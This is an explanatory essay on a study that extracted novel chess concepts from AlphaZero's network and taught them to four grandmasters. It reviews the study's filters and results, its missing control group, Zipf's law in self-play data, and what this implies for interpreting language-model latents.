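$$\text{novelty} = \lVert\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_k^{\text{human}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_k^{\text{AlphaZero}}\rVert^2 .$$

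If the human directions leave 40% of $\mathbf{v}$ unexplained and AlphaZero's leave 25%, the novelty is 0.15. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The novelty filter is fairly lenient. A concept can pass even if human games explain most of it. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should have some advantage in reconstructing them.

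### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each spent about two hours solving puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They spent the next hour studying AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, then two more hours solving new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written reasoning was not wrong.

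The version published in 2025 gives the scores without saying which player is which.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the spread of gains and losses across concepts implies one of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

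In the first position for one concept the players had to learn, the grandmaster chose the natural move of developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the defences around Black's king, although the detour seems to achieve little. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is normally a bad trade, and has the better game. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved to h6.

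In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the pawn push "not natural". Before studying AlphaZero's continuations, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, and afterwards solved two of four new ones.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but AlphaZero seems to combine them in a new way and use them in new situations. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve piece placement and restrict the opponent, but they admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. Their description could be wrong even if the direction in the network is meaningful.

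*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) offers a way to check such descriptions. It scores an explanation on how well the pattern it describes carries over to new positions. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked to explain a move. Their average score nearly tripled with a method that looks for properties that one continuation has and the other lacks, much as Schut and colleagues did with activations.

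### What the improvement proves

The study had no control group, so it isn't clear that the players learned these particular concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or an hour with AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this second effect is less likely in such experienced players, but can't rule it out. They had trained some of the student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, and could have had a second group of grandmasters study such positions too.

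Broader evidence that people can learn from such programs comes from Go. A 2023 study by Shin and others, cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), found that after superhuman programs arrived, human players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. That study involves far more than four players, but it doesn't test whether they learned a specific concept from inside a network.

The baseline scores also complicate the claim that the concepts were new. Before studying anything, the players found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, and the fourth player found it in six of 16. After seeing one of AlphaZero's plans, a grandmaster called it strong but "within [the] human perspective". The first player scored zero and is the only one who seems to have lacked all the concepts tested.

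When a grandmaster chooses a different move from AlphaZero's, that doesn't necessarily mean the grandmaster lacks a concept, either. In one endgame, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster understood this but thought it was the wrong practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero was trained against an equally strong opponent and wasn't rewarded for setting such traps. The grandmaster and AlphaZero had different goals, so more examples wouldn't remove the disagreement.

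Even so, noise is a poor explanation for the surviving concepts, because directions that reflected accidents of training would not be expected to help a student network with positions it had never seen. A pull towards more common ideas is also a poor explanation, since AlphaZero's moves often broke the usual rules about protecting the king and keeping valuable pieces. The explanation that fits best is that AlphaZero groups positions differently, but two tests that would support it are missing. The first is whether the concepts recur with another seed. They might not, since they all came from one training run and the student was an earlier version of the same network. The second is whether strengthening the directions for the new concepts improves AlphaZero's play. The team showed that strengthening the directions for known strategic themes helped it solve puzzles on those themes, but they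 report no such test for the new concepts.

The study can't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans are unable to learn, because its first filter discarded any direction that a student network failed to learn from examples. The rejected directions probably include a lot of noise, but they could also include useful concepts that are hard to teach. Even with one of the concepts that were kept, which involved giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found the right move before studying the concept but missed the right move in a later puzzle.

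### Rare positions and rare concepts

Self-play also produces a long tail of rare positions. If players had two equally likely choices at every move, the starting position would appear in every game, each of the two possible next positions in half of the games, and each of the four after that in a quarter. The number of possible positions would double with each move while the frequency of each position halved, so the frequencies would roughly follow Zipf's law.

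Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found this pattern in networks trained by AlphaZero's method on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. In Connect Four, they compared each network's forecasts with the true outcome under perfect play. The errors generally grew as positions became rarer, though larger networks made smaller errors. The rarer positions were easier, since they tend to come late in the game, when a conventional solver needs far less time to work out the result. Difficulty therefore can't explain why the errors grew, which was probably due to the positions' rarity.

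Oware was an exception to the pattern that larger networks play better. Players remove pieces from the board, so many games end in the same few positions. Larger networks predicted these common positions better but the openings worse, and beyond a certain size they played worse overall. Neumann and Gros suspect that the networks forgot what they had learned about openings as the expected results of those positions changed during training.

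None of these experiments used chess, and the main analysis left out positions that appeared only once, which were the majority. Neumann and Gros cite a related experiment with a chess network that learned from human games with computer evaluations. The network solved puzzles better after training on all positions equally often than after training on each position as often as people reach it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the main network from the same work plays at grandmaster level in ordinary chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

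A rare position can be an example of a common concept. Schut and colleagues took their prototypes from a sample of 30,000 positions in AlphaZero's games, and each concept they taught needed at least eight prototypes. That suggests a frequency of at least one in 3,750 positions. The training run that McGrath and colleagues describe used a million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 4.1 billion positions counting repeats. At that rate, a concept would come up about 1.1 million times. Even if it appeared only in games from the last tenth of training, the network would see over 100,000 examples.

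The new concepts were therefore probably not rare in AlphaZero's own experience, although no one has directly counted how often they occur there or in human games. AlphaZero learned them late, which may mean that they were less common than basic concepts or that they were harder. The novelty filter compares directions in the activations, so it could classify a concept that people use only occasionally as new, because such a concept contributes little to the main human directions. The grandmasters probably lacked the extensive practice with these ideas that AlphaZero had.

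Unlike a new chess game, whose result follows from the rules, text that a language model generates about an obscure mineral adds no evidence, because the model is only repeating or inventing what it says. An odd grouping of minerals is therefore much more likely than an odd chess plan to come from too few examples.

Researchers could still use the teaching test to check a latent that groups obscure minerals strangely. They could train an earlier version of the model on some of the texts that activate the latent, then see whether it predicts other true statements about those minerals better than it does after training on random texts about minerals. For the rarest minerals, however, there may be too few independent texts for both training and testing.
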